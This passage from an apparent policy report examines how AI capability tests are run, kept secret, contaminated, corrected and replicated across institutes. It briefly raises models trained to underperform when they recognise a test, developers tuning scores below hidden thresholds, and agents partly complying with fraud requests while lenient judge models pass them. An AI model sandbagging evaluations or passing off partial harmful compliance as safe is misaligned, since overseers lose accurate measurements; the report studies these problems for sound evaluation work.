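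This evaluation does well on four of the five tests for a cumulative science (correction, comparison, extension and record-keeping) but worse on the fifth, repetition. NIST can rerun a stored program on its stored photographs, but nobody outside NIST can repeat the whole measurement, and developers had little chance of spotting the faulty mugshots themselves.

### Releasing the data afterwards

An evaluator can reduce this problem by releasing test data after the competition. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run since 1992, does this for search engines. NIST gives every team the same documents and questions, and each team returns the documents its system ranks highest for each question. NIST pools the top documents from every list, and human assessors judge whether each one is relevant. The teams can't see these judgments while they compete, but NIST publishes them afterwards.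 Years later, a student with a new search method can test it on the same questions and compare it with the original entries.

The method can underrate a new system that finds relevant documents no original entrant found, because nobody judged those documents and the usual scoring counts them as irrelevant. Later researchers were able to discover and measure this problem because they had the judgments. In biometrics, NIST likewise kept the data from its Multiple Biometric Grand Challenge available to researchers after the participation period ended.

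Evaluations in this tradition are therefore partly open and partly closed. In face recognition, NIST hides the test items and developers hide their code, but NIST publishes the protocol, the scoring and the results. TREC hides the answers for a few months. The NSA keeps all five parts of its cyber benchmark secret, and NIST's record supports withholding only the tasks. The comparison has limits. A false negative rate would hardly help a criminal evade a camera, but a detailed account of where an AI model succeeded in a cyberattack could help an attacker. That risk is a good reason to withhold transcripts and milestone scores, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of attempts or the margin of error.

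### AI 800-2 and the comments on it

CAISI released the draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks). It groups its advice into choosing the objective and benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems.

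The practices CAISI recommends are familiar from other laboratory sciences. Evaluators should define what they want to measure before picking a benchmark, document the settings, check the test for bugs and state the uncertainty. CAISI also suggests that they consider publishing results for each question as well as the average, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. A classified laboratory could follow nearly all of these practices without disclosing anything publicly, and it could share the question-level results and transcripts with other cleared teams.

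In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study AI agents objected that the draft concentrates on capability and neglects reliability. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of a set of tasks. One fails on the same tasks every time, so its users can learn to avoid them. The other fails on different tasks in each run, so its users never know when to trust it. Both have the same accuracy, and an evaluator cannot distinguish them from a single run.

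The Princeton group had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task, and found that reliability improved much less than accuracy between early 2024 and late 2025. The group asked CAISI to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

The group also found that mistakes in an answer key distort some measures more than others. τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer service tasks, contained grading errors, so an agent that was confident and right could lose marks and appear overconfident. When the group used only a verified set of tasks, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success. An outside team could make this correction because it had the tasks and the answers. With a secret test, the correction would depend on someone with access noticing that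 the agents seemed strangely overconfident.

No final version of AI 800-2 seems to have appeared, and because CAISI has not published the comments, outsiders cannot tell which ones it has accepted. Other institutions have begun to use the draft anyway. A July guide from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, refers readers to the draft for topics the guide does not cover, such as how to test agents.

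### AI 800-3 and the two meanings of a score

In February 2026 NIST published AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for AI evaluation, without first issuing a draft for comment. NIST's *New Report* explains the central distinction in AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

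The two often have nearly the same estimated value but different uncertainties. Suppose a test has *n* questions and the model attempts each one *k* times. Let *B* be the variance between questions in the model's chance of success, and *W* the average variance between attempts at the same question. In the simplest case, where the questions are a random sample and the attempts are independent, the squared standard errors are:

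- benchmark accuracy: *W*/(*nk*)
- generalized accuracy: (*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*

A model that always solves 50 questions out of 100 and always fails the other 50 has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 50%, with no uncertainty, because every run would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy has a standard error of 5 percentage points, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder for it, and repeating the same questions would not reduce that error. If a model instead has an even chance of solving each question, a single run gives a standard error of 5 points for both kinds of accuracy, and 25 runs reduce both to 1 point.

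Weir, the invented test of an attack on a water utility, has only one simulated network. A thousand attempts would measure a model's success rate on that network very precisely, but we would learn little about its success against other utilities. A government that publishes only a score and a margin of error should therefore say whether the margin applies only to the systems tested or also to others like them.

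NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical methods common in other fields. A simple version uses the item response formula that CAISI already uses to compare models, and assumes that question difficulty follows a bell curve. The method needs more assumptions than a plain average, but if they hold, it gives narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy. NIST demonstrated it on 22 language models and three public benchmarks.

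The method can also show how a model fails. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple data tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, their results were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more from question to question.

On GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings had little relation to how hard the questions were for models. Different things may be hard for people and for models, or the ratings may be wrong. A classified laboratory could run the same check on its own questions, since the method is public and needs only the table of scores.

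### The AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026, a month after CAISI's public assessments stopped, another part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, announced the AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE (NIST, 2026). This public programme resembles the face recognition evaluation. Data providers contribute a private dataset and a task, and model providers submit models for NIST to run on them. The first three tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, use models that interpret images.

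In its road map, NIST (2026) promises a public leaderboard that will give the dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty for each named model. The data will stay hidden from developers. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks and to add enough security to handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but doesn't require a clearance to see. A water company might then contribute real operating data that it would never publish, and models' scores on those data would still be public.

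This is still mostly a plan. AITE began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists August as the scheduled start of the evaluation period. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST plans to add language tests. None of the tasks announced so far covers an ability that the classified programmes test.

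### Three complaints about the process

Critics can fairly call the process slow. In March 2025, NIST announced a pilot to speed up AI standards and widen participation by writing early texts, called "zero drafts", and handing them to standards bodies. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the first full draft, came out sixteen months later, when the one on testing was still an outline. NIST expects the texts to change again during formal standardisation, and developers release several generations of models in that time.

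A measurement method does not have to change with every model, though. Face recognition developers replaced most of their technology between 2014 and 2018, and NIST could still compare the results. People can also use a draft before it is final, as NAAIMES has done with AI 800-2. A delay in publishing guidance does more damage when the method is out of date, for example if guidance for question-and-answer tests arrives after most serious testing has moved to agents.

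Companies may also dominate the comments. They have the staff to write them and the most to gain, and a January 2026 report published by NIST describes the US approach to standards as led by the private sector. Besides the Princeton researchers, a group of civil rights organisations also responded to AI 800-2. Their letter, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), praises the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and asks CAISI to expand it. But we can't tell from two letters who wrote the rest, or whose advice CAISI took. CAISI could largely settle both questions by publishing the comments with its replies.

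The tradition also favours what is easy to measure. A face match can be marked right or wrong, but how much an AI system would help a criminal gang depends on the gang. CAISI acknowledges part of this in AI 800-2, which, according to ExecutiveGov, describes benchmarks as best suited to structured tasks with stable, verifiable answers. NIST has tried a broader approach in ARIA, a pilot programme that examines how people use AI systems in realistic conditions. GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes how ARIA combines experts' annotations with feedback from human testers. This covers more of what matters, but human judgments are expensive to repeat and may differ between groups of testers. Evaluators doing classified work face the same difficulty, though intelligence about real attackers could help them choose better tasks.

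### Why the Bureau gave up its weapons work

NIST's predecessor, the National Bureau of Standards, once did a great deal of classified work. During and after the Second World War, it developed guided missiles and proximity fuzes, which detonate a shell or bomb near its target. The Korean War expanded this work so much that the military supplied 80% of the Bureau's budget in fiscal year 1952. NIST's official history, *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*, judges that the Bureau almost lost its identity as the country's measurement laboratory.

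In 1953 the Secretary of Commerce asked a committee of scientists and engineers, under Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to review the Bureau. The committee concluded that the military programmes were harming the basic work on standards because of their size, the secrecy of much of the work, overcrowded laboratories, and the loss of experienced staff to military projects that offered faster promotion. The classified work, the committee wrote, "has brought about secrecy, limited freedom of movement, and other restrictions" that did not suit basic research. Staff time on the basic programmes had fallen from 1,330 person-years in 1950 to 1,032 in 1952.

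The committee's members and their consultants inspected the secret weapons projects and found them in very good order, with competent staff. They recommended the transfer only because they expected no loss of quality or speed. The Bureau lost four divisions on 27 September 1953, according to NIST's history of the period. Physics Today later reported that these divisions had about 40% of the Bureau's staff. The fuze work went to the Army and the missile work to the Navy.

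This episode is evidence about how secret work can affect the open work beside it, but offers little evidence about whether secret measurement can be good. Even the effect on open work can't be attributed to secrecy alone, because nobody can separate it from the effects of money, space and promotion. The committee wanted the Bureau to keep its work for the Atomic Energy Commission and many smaller defence projects because they strengthened its basic research. Two committee members had also visited Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which still did some military work but kept it smaller than its basic programmes.

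The Bureau's public work also caused trouble that year. The government had dismissed the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, and then reinstated him, in a dispute over the Bureau's unfavourable tests of a commercial car-battery additive. Under the Kelly Committee's remedy, the Secretary of Commerce would set the non-technical policy for testing commercial products, and the director would decide the technical content.

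## Does keeping a test secret make its results more valid?

Supporters of secret testing can make three claims about validity: developers cannot train a model on tasks they have never seen, they cannot easily aim for a score just below a threshold they do not know, and an agency that watches real attackers can write tasks that resemble what those attackers do. The evidence for the first claim is good, but the other two still rest mostly on argument. Secrecy also makes mistakes in a task harder to find, because fewer people can check it.

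### Training on the test

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a test's questions or answers, so that its score partly reflects memorization. This can happen without cheating, because developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, where people post and discuss public benchmarks.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. But the projects are public, and so are the human programmers' original fixes.

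OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on every task. GPT-5 had the original fix and the tests, and 15 turns to elicit details from the other model. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and in the strongest cases another checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description. Google's model reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, from little more than the task's ID.

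Memory also seems to have helped models pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, involving the software Django, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced the parameter around version 4.1.

The audit shows that contamination happened, but not how much it inflated the scores. OpenAI did not report what share of the tasks each model had memorized, or how far its score would fall without them.

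FrontierMath allows a more direct comparison. It is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps mostly unpublished. OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to many of the problems and solutions, while Epoch holds out the rest. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has all the problems and Epoch holds out only some of the solutions. Tier 4 is the hardest group. If OpenAI had trained its models on the material it can see, they should do better on those problems than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give results for two OpenAI models.

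| Model | Problems | Score where OpenAI had access | Score on held-out part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Both models did worse on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the visible problems in the easier tiers, but neither this difference nor its Tier 4 difference was statistically significant. The held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier, and there are only 20 of them, compared with the 28 that OpenAI has. So there is no evidence here that access made the test less valid, though a modest effect could easily go undetected.

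A model may also be able to answer a secret question using published work. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently after finding a shortcut in a 2011 preprint. A secret hacking task built around a published software flaw would have the same weakness.

The website Live in the Future contrasts a 2.7% gap between American and Chinese models on public benchmarks with the eight-month gap CAISI found when it tested DeepSeek V4. This contrast doesn't measure how much contamination inflated the Chinese model's public scores, because percentages and months are different units and CAISI chose only two of its nine benchmarks for resistance to contamination.

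### Aiming below a secret threshold

Weir, the invented water-utility test, triggers its alarm when more than three of ten attempts succeed. A developer that knew this rule and wanted to avoid the alarm could weaken its model's hacking skills until the model's success rate on a similar test was 20%. The alarm would then go off about 12% of the time, compared with about 35% at a success rate of 30%. A developer that didn't know the rule couldn't calculate these odds, so it would have to either weaken the model much further or accept the risk of triggering the alarm.

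Keeping the threshold secret protects the verdict more than it protects the score. If the developer has really made its model worse at hacking, a low score is accurate. The score is misleading only if the model does worse on the test than elsewhere, for example because it has learned to underperform when it recognises a test. A developer could train a model to do this without knowing the threshold.

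Verdicts also gradually reveal the threshold. If a developer could measure its models on a perfect imitation of the test, and scores didn't vary by chance, each well-chosen submission would halve the range in which the threshold could lie, so seven submissions would locate it to within one percentage point. Real tests are noisy and developers submit few models, so this would take much longer, but companies could speed it up by comparing verdicts.

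The argument so far rests on reasoning about incentives. Data could support it if scores clustered just below published thresholds but not below secret ones. Economists look for the same pattern in incomes just below tax thresholds. With only a few dozen advanced AI models, the pattern would be harder to detect than it is among millions of taxpayers.

### Mistakes in hidden tasks

Expert mathematicians peer-reviewed FrontierMath's problems. Epoch AI also ordered second reviews of a random sample, found errors in about one problem in 20, and paid people for finding more. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of these flags were right.

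After a human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June. The change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Errors were about as common in Tier 4 (38%) as in the easier tiers (43%).

The second reviewers probably missed many errors because one of these problems can take a mathematician hours or days to solve. AI models had become good enough to help find such errors. Months earlier, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI had found two problems on which the model had wrongly been denied credit.

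Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". Every model scored higher on the corrected version, and the rankings stayed similar. The original set therefore ranked the models fairly well but understated their abilities, which matters for a government test with a fixed threshold. If a third of the tasks reject every correct solution, a model that could solve 40% of sound tasks scores about 27% and falls below a 30% threshold for raising concern.

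Public tasks had many errors too. In the same audit that found contamination, OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. That is at least 16% of the whole set, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required details the description never mentioned. One task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another task, the description covered one bug, but the tests also checked for two others.

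Three experts had reviewed each of these tasks in 2024, and the set had then been public for 18 months, but the flaws remained.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement and later audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

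Some of these flaws raised scores. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so at least 105 of the passes came from broken tasks. Some tests were so lenient that an incomplete fix would pass. On other tasks, the models may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original fix.

All three sets of tasks were badly flawed, but the audits used different methods on different kinds of task, so they don't show that hidden tasks contain more errors than public ones. The clearer difference is that outsiders can check public tasks for themselves. Anyone can look up the "get_annotation" task and decide whether OpenAI is right about it, but Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's problems, so outsiders have to trust it about most of the errors and corrections. OpenAI's second audit also left out the private part of SWE-bench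 Pro, so that part's error rate remains unknown.

A classified laboratory could copy these methods by hiring six engineers with security clearances for each task and running an AI reviewer on a secure network. But it would still have to decide to look for errors, and Epoch's first estimate of one error in 20 might have persuaded many laboratories that they didn't need to.

### What readers can learn from DualChem

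DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI built with CAISI, has hidden questions but published scores. According to FedScoop, the government chose the subject. Experts selected the 600 questions, on topics including molecular design and methods of synthesis, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic and ambiguous, whereas earlier tests focused on openly harmful requests. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, defended keeping the questions secret by arguing that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests.

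The best of the roughly 30 models scored about 67%, compared with about 50% for a typical one. If each model answered each question once, the choice of questions gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about four points, so the 17-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, expected the models to refuse more often when they judged a question to be high in risk and low in benefit, but found no such relationship. This result doesn't depend on the answer key, because it compares a model's own assessment of a question with whether the model then refused to answer it.

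The 67% is much harder to interpret, because readers can't tell from the score alone whether the errors are in the model's answers or the official ones. A mediocre model could score 67% on a sound test, but if a third of the official answers were wrong, a perfect chemist would also score about 67%.

An evaluator can provide evidence that an answer key is sound without releasing any questions. For *ChemExplain*, another chemistry benchmark, eight chemists answered a sample of 600 questions without seeing the papers the questions came from. *ChemExplain* (2026) reports that at least five of the eight chose the official answer on 94% of the questions, although the chemists' average score was 73.3%. Agreement like this makes a badly flawed answer key unlikely.

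Readers can check more when the questions are public. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on a fixed public copy of WMDP-Chem, a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemical knowledge. The models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Anyone can rerun the test or dispute an answer, but the models may have trained on its questions. The report states that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an ability to make chemical weapons, and the same is true of accuracy on DualChem.

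### Tasks built on intelligence

An intelligence agency may know what tools a criminal gang uses, where its members get stuck and what kind of help they look for. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists what a test of dangerous capabilities should measure, including the harmful outcome, the actor and the means it already has, the bottleneck that the model removes, and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. Such intelligence could improve most of these measurements, especially of what the actor can already do, which outsiders often have to guess.

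CAISI has sought specialist knowledge of this kind. In October 2025, the contractor Signature Science (2025) announced that CAISI had selected it to develop chemical and biological benchmarks under an agreement worth up to $3 million. The company promised to apply its expertise in biological and chemical threats. The agreement shows that the government values such expertise, but not that the resulting tasks predict real attacks any better.

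A well-informed threat model can still be wrong. Weir assumes that five people with a stolen password need help finding a flaw in the control software. Suppose that assumption comes from good intelligence about one gang, but most gangs bribe an employee instead. The test would then measure help with a step that most attackers skip. Or suppose the utility's staff can switch the pumps to manual control within minutes. A water engineer would probably notice that, but few have clearances. Agencies also know most about the groups they already watch, so their picture of attackers may be detailed but unrepresentative.

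Public tests have a weak link to real harm as well. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers describe only as "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks". Outside biologists can at least dispute that theory because it is public.

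### Outcomes that could test a threat model

A threat model predicts that certain people will be able to do something with AI that they otherwise could not, and the most direct safe test of that prediction is a trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without access to AI models. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the benchmarks also had scores from experts who had only the internet, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

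The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, so a test like DualChem, which scores the model by itself, may overstate how much a novice would gain. But the trial used computer-based tasks, and someone who succeeds at those could still fail at a laboratory bench.

An agency could run a similar trial on its secret threat model, with volunteers whose skills match those of the attackers it describes. If the volunteers without AI got past the supposed bottleneck easily, the threat model would be wrong.

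Real events provide another check, mainly in cybersecurity, where attacks are frequent. Epoch AI has tracked reported software vulnerabilities since 2022 and found a sharp rise in serious ones around late March 2026, when Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model. An agency whose test had shown a jump in the ability to find flaws could count this as some support for its result. But these are reports to a public register, many of them from defenders, and other factors may have contributed to the rise. Records of break-ins would be better evidence, especially if investigators could establish where an AI model had helped and compare that with the bottleneck in the threat model.

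Biological and nuclear attacks are so rare that years without one provide little evidence of whether a test was right. In every field, results also become harder to check if governments act on them. If Weir's alarm leads a developer to restrict its model and no attack follows, either the restriction worked or the threat was never real. Agencies could learn more from models that passed the test. If criminals later used one to break into a water utility, the test had missed something. Investigators would need to know the test's assumptions, but need-to-know rules might prevent them from finding out.

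### How long secrecy helps

Test items benefit most from secrecy, which is why NIST hides the photographs in its face recognition test. The benefit lasts only until developers learn the items, and running the test can reveal them. If Scale tested the models on DualChem through the developers' own online services, those companies received all 600 questions, and only contracts and company policy would keep the questions out of future training data.

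A developer can also benefit from test items without training on them. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* asked whether OpenAI might have used the problems to validate a separate model that guides reasoning during training. An employee who learned that Weir involved pump controllers could collect more training material about them without copying any tasks.

Classification gives stronger protection here than a contract does. A laboratory cannot lawfully send classified tasks through a commercial service, so it has to run the model on an approved secure system, where the developer cannot observe the test. If the developer's cleared engineers help set up the test, some of this protection is lost.

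Evaluators have other ways to prevent contamination, and some let them publish everything. Scale AI's *SciPredict* asks models to predict the results of experiments from papers that first appeared online after 31 March 2025. This works for models trained on older data and stops working as developers train on newer papers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* presents 68 mathematical conjectures in a form that lets a computer check any proposed proof. Because the conjectures are unsolved, there is no answer to leak. Hacking tasks are somewhat similar, because a break-in either works or doesn't. A laboratory could publish its method for generating simulated networks and keep only the next network secret. It could release each network after use, unless the network contained real flaws that nobody had fixed.

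Keeping the threshold secret helps somewhat while developers have seen few verdicts. Apart from any secret attack tools, the harness and the scoring method gain little from secrecy, and outsiders could find errors in them if they were published. Secrecy does not make a threat model more accurate. The threat model's advantage comes from the intelligence behind it, and the agency accepts secrecy in order to use that intelligence. The agency may have to protect its sources for decades, long after developers have replaced every model tested.

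## Can restricted evaluations be replicated and compared between institutions?

An agency may keep a threat model secret for decades, but another institution may have only months to repeat the agency's test before the developer replaces the AI model. How much it can do in that time depends on which parts of the test it receives.

A second laboratory can replicate an evaluation by rerunning the same tasks on the same model, rebuilding the test from a written description, or testing the same claim by another method.

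To rerun Weir, the invented test of an attack on a water utility, a second laboratory would use a copy of the twenty simulated machines and the original agent program. If the first laboratory counted four successes in ten and the second counted none, one of them may have set something up wrongly. But a rerun would repeat any mistake in the tasks themselves, because the copy would contain it too.

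To rebuild Weir, a second team would construct its own network from a description in which five people with one stolen password want to reach a pump controller. If the two teams' results differed, the description might have left out something important, or one network might be harder than the other.

A laboratory could test the claim by another method, such as giving the model to five volunteers with ordinary IT skills and watching how far they got. If the result agreed with Weir's, that would be better evidence than a successful rerun, because such different methods are unlikely to share a mistake. If the results disagreed, nobody would know at first which was wrong.

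The table shows who could attempt each kind of replication, depending on why the evaluator withheld the material.

| Reason for withholding | Rerun the same tasks | Rebuild the test from its description | Test the claim by another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Cleared people with a need to know | The same people, or anyone if the agency publishes a description | Anyone with the model, if the claim is public |
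| Restricted Data (nuclear) | People with a nuclear clearance and a need to know | The same people | In practice, mostly the same people |
| Controlled unclassified information | People with a lawful government purpose | The same people, or anyone if the agency publishes a description | Anyone with the model, if the claim is public |
| Commercial confidentiality of the model | People the company allows | Anyone, but only the company's partners can run it on the same version | Anyone, but only on the released version |
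| Evaluator's choice | People the evaluator allows | Anyone, if the evaluator publishes its method | Anyone with the model, if the claim is public |

AI evaluations about nuclear weapons are the hardest for outsiders to replicate, because a physicist who wrote new questions about weapon design and collected correct answers might create Restricted Data.

Among the other rows, testing by another method requires the least access, but it requires a testable claim. Someone could test the claim that a model can take over a small, undefended corporate network, but they couldn't test the claim that it has crossed a classified threshold unless the agency also explained what a model above the threshold can do.

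### Getting hold of the same model

An evaluator may not be able to recheck a score on the same model, whereas a steelworks can usually buy more of the same certified steel to check its carbon readings. Companies run closed models on their own servers and can withdraw them at any time. Anthropic has retired the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the American and British institutes tested in 2024, so outsiders could not repeat that evaluation even if they had every task. They can still download Llama-3.1 405B, the open model that the institutes used for a different exercise around the same time.

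One name can also cover several versions of a model. UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview (versions saved at different stages of development) and reported a higher success rate for the newer one. A laboratory that tried to replicate the older checkpoint's result using the newer one would be testing a different version. Evaluators should therefore record the exact version identifier and, if the developer agrees, preferably keep a copy of that version.

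Government evaluators often receive versions of models with the safeguards removed, which nobody else can obtain if the model is closed. Evaluations of open-weight models are easier to replicate in this respect. CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 notes that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. An outsider could therefore approximate the version without safeguards, although the method used to remove them can affect the model's other abilities.

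The harness keeps changing too. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, the public programming test, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, and attributes this to probable differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from models to systems of several agents means "introducing a lot more sources of variance".

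A classified laboratory can deal with much of this by archiving the harness with an open-weight model on its own computers. It could then rerun an old test years later to see whether its measurements had drifted. This would require storage and careful control of software updates, but no outside access.

### What a second laboratory adds

Interlaboratory studies separate the scatter within laboratories from the extra scatter between them. If σ is the standard deviation of each kind of scatter, then for a single result from any one laboratory,

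σ²(total) = σ²(within) + σ²(between)

If the standard deviation is 3 points within laboratories and 6 points between them, the total standard deviation is √(3² + 6²), or about 6.7 points.

Repeating the test at one laboratory reduces only the first term. Averaging ten runs lowers the within-laboratory standard deviation from 3 points to about 0.9, but the total standard deviation falls only from 6.7 to 6.1. The laboratory might correctly report a 95% margin of about 2 points for its average, but a reader predicting other laboratories' results should allow a margin of about 12 points.

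A single laboratory cannot estimate the second term, because its peculiarities affect every run in the same way. It can get a partial idea by having two of its teams build separate harnesses, but those teams will probably share training, tasks and assumptions. If no other agency runs the NSA's cyber benchmark, the NSA could repeat each test a thousand times and still not know whether another competent laboratory would get the same result.

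NIST's AI Technology Evaluation has the same gap, because only NIST runs the models on the private datasets. A single test environment is well suited to ranking models, because any quirk of the environment affects all of them, though perhaps not equally. It is less suited to deciding whether a model exceeds a fixed threshold, because a quirk that lowers every score by 6 points could put a dangerous model below the threshold.

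### Three institutes, one model

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B, in autumn 2024. They were preparing for the first meeting of the network, which is now called NAAIMES and has ten members, according to UK AISI (2026).

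One test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and two of them used the same eight examples. Britain measured 94.8% accuracy, the United States 96.4% and Singapore 89.9%.

The institutes then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in token limits, which can cut a model off before it finishes, and in output parsing, which extracts the final answer from the model's text. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2% and the standard deviation between the three institutes' scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9.

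Britain had reported a margin of 0.6 points and the United States 0.5. Both margins may have been right for each country's own measurements, but a reader could not have inferred from either that a third institute's result could be several points away.

The institutes noticed the problem from each other's scores alone, but they needed code and transcripts to find its cause. Two agencies running a secret test could likewise detect a disagreement without sharing tasks, but would probably have to share them to resolve it.

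The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes unanswerable questions. The scores below combine precision and recall.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |

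The standard deviation between institutes was 4.7 points, more than ten times the margins of 0.3 and 0.4 that the American and British institutes reported. Three institutes are too few to estimate this figure well; if institutes' averages follow a bell curve, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times as large. The institutes also chose to vary their prompts, so the figure applies to institutes that share only a broad strategy. Institutes that used the same prompts would presumably differ less.

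It is debatable whether institutions should copy each other's test procedures exactly. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published in July 2026, recommends keeping the scoring criteria and graders identical when comparing results. It allows prompts to differ if the aim is to find the best that each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may hide another's ability. Evaluators who adjust a procedure should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A classified laboratory could keep this record in its own files, but a second cleared laboratory would need it to rebuild the test properly.

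The guide covers only automated tests with existing sets of questions. It does not cover agents, though the governments' most important cyber tests now use them.

### Disagreements about agents

The network's second exercise compared how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third exercise, which dealt with agents and had two parts.

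For the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the institutes translated English tasks into eight languages. Singapore ran the main tests on two models, with 156 tasks per language. Human annotators from the participating countries and two other language models then judged whether each agent had behaved safely.

One judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Some disagreements were about whether the request itself was malicious. When a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, the annotators classed the request as malicious and the judge models classed it as harmless. In other cases, an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The annotators counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judge models counted it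 as a pass.

The judge models were usually more lenient than human readers, so an institute that relied on them would tend to report safer agents than one that had people read the transcripts. Repeating the evaluations could not reduce this between-laboratory difference.

The human annotators also sometimes disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some forced every case into pass or fail, while others more readily marked cases as impossible to assess. Each model was also run only once in each language, so a difference of a few points between languages means very little.

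The other part concerned hacking. The British institute, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level challenges, and on InterCode's 79 challenges. They gave each model ten attempts per task and varied one setting at a time. Neither changing the prompt nor removing one of the agent's tools had a significant effect. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. These two models were much weaker than today's best, which may make better use of large budgets.

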